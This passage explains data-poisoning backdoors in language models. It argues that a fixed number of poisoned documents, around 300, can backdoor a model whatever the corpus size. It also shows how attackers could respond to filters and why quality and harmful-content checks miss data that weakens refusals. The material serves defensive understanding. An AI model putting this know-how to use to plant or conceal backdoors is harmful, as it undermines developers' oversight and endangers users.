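The attack depends on how many poisoned documents the model sees, so adding clean text gives little protection, even though it reduces their share of the corpus. Three hundred documents would be 0.03% of a corpus of a million documents but only 0.00003% of one with a billion. Removing poisoned documents still helps. A filter that caught 90% of the 300 would leave 30, but the attacker could respond by planting more or making them harder to recognise.

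The main backdoor in these experiments only made the model produce gibberish, so a more complicated behaviour might need more poisoned documents. Later safety training might also weaken the backdoor. But the result removes one reason to think that size alone protects the largest models.

Filters for quality and harmful content catch only some poisoned data. Li and colleagues found that selecting fine-tuning data by quality removed many openly harmful examples, but some of the highest-scoring examples, including ones that looked harmless, still weakened refusals. Quality scores measure how well written or useful a text is, and content checks look for harmful material, but neither measures how training on the text affects a model's refusals. To measure that, a developer has to train a model on the data and test it, and the test can still miss a backdoor if nobody tries the trigger.
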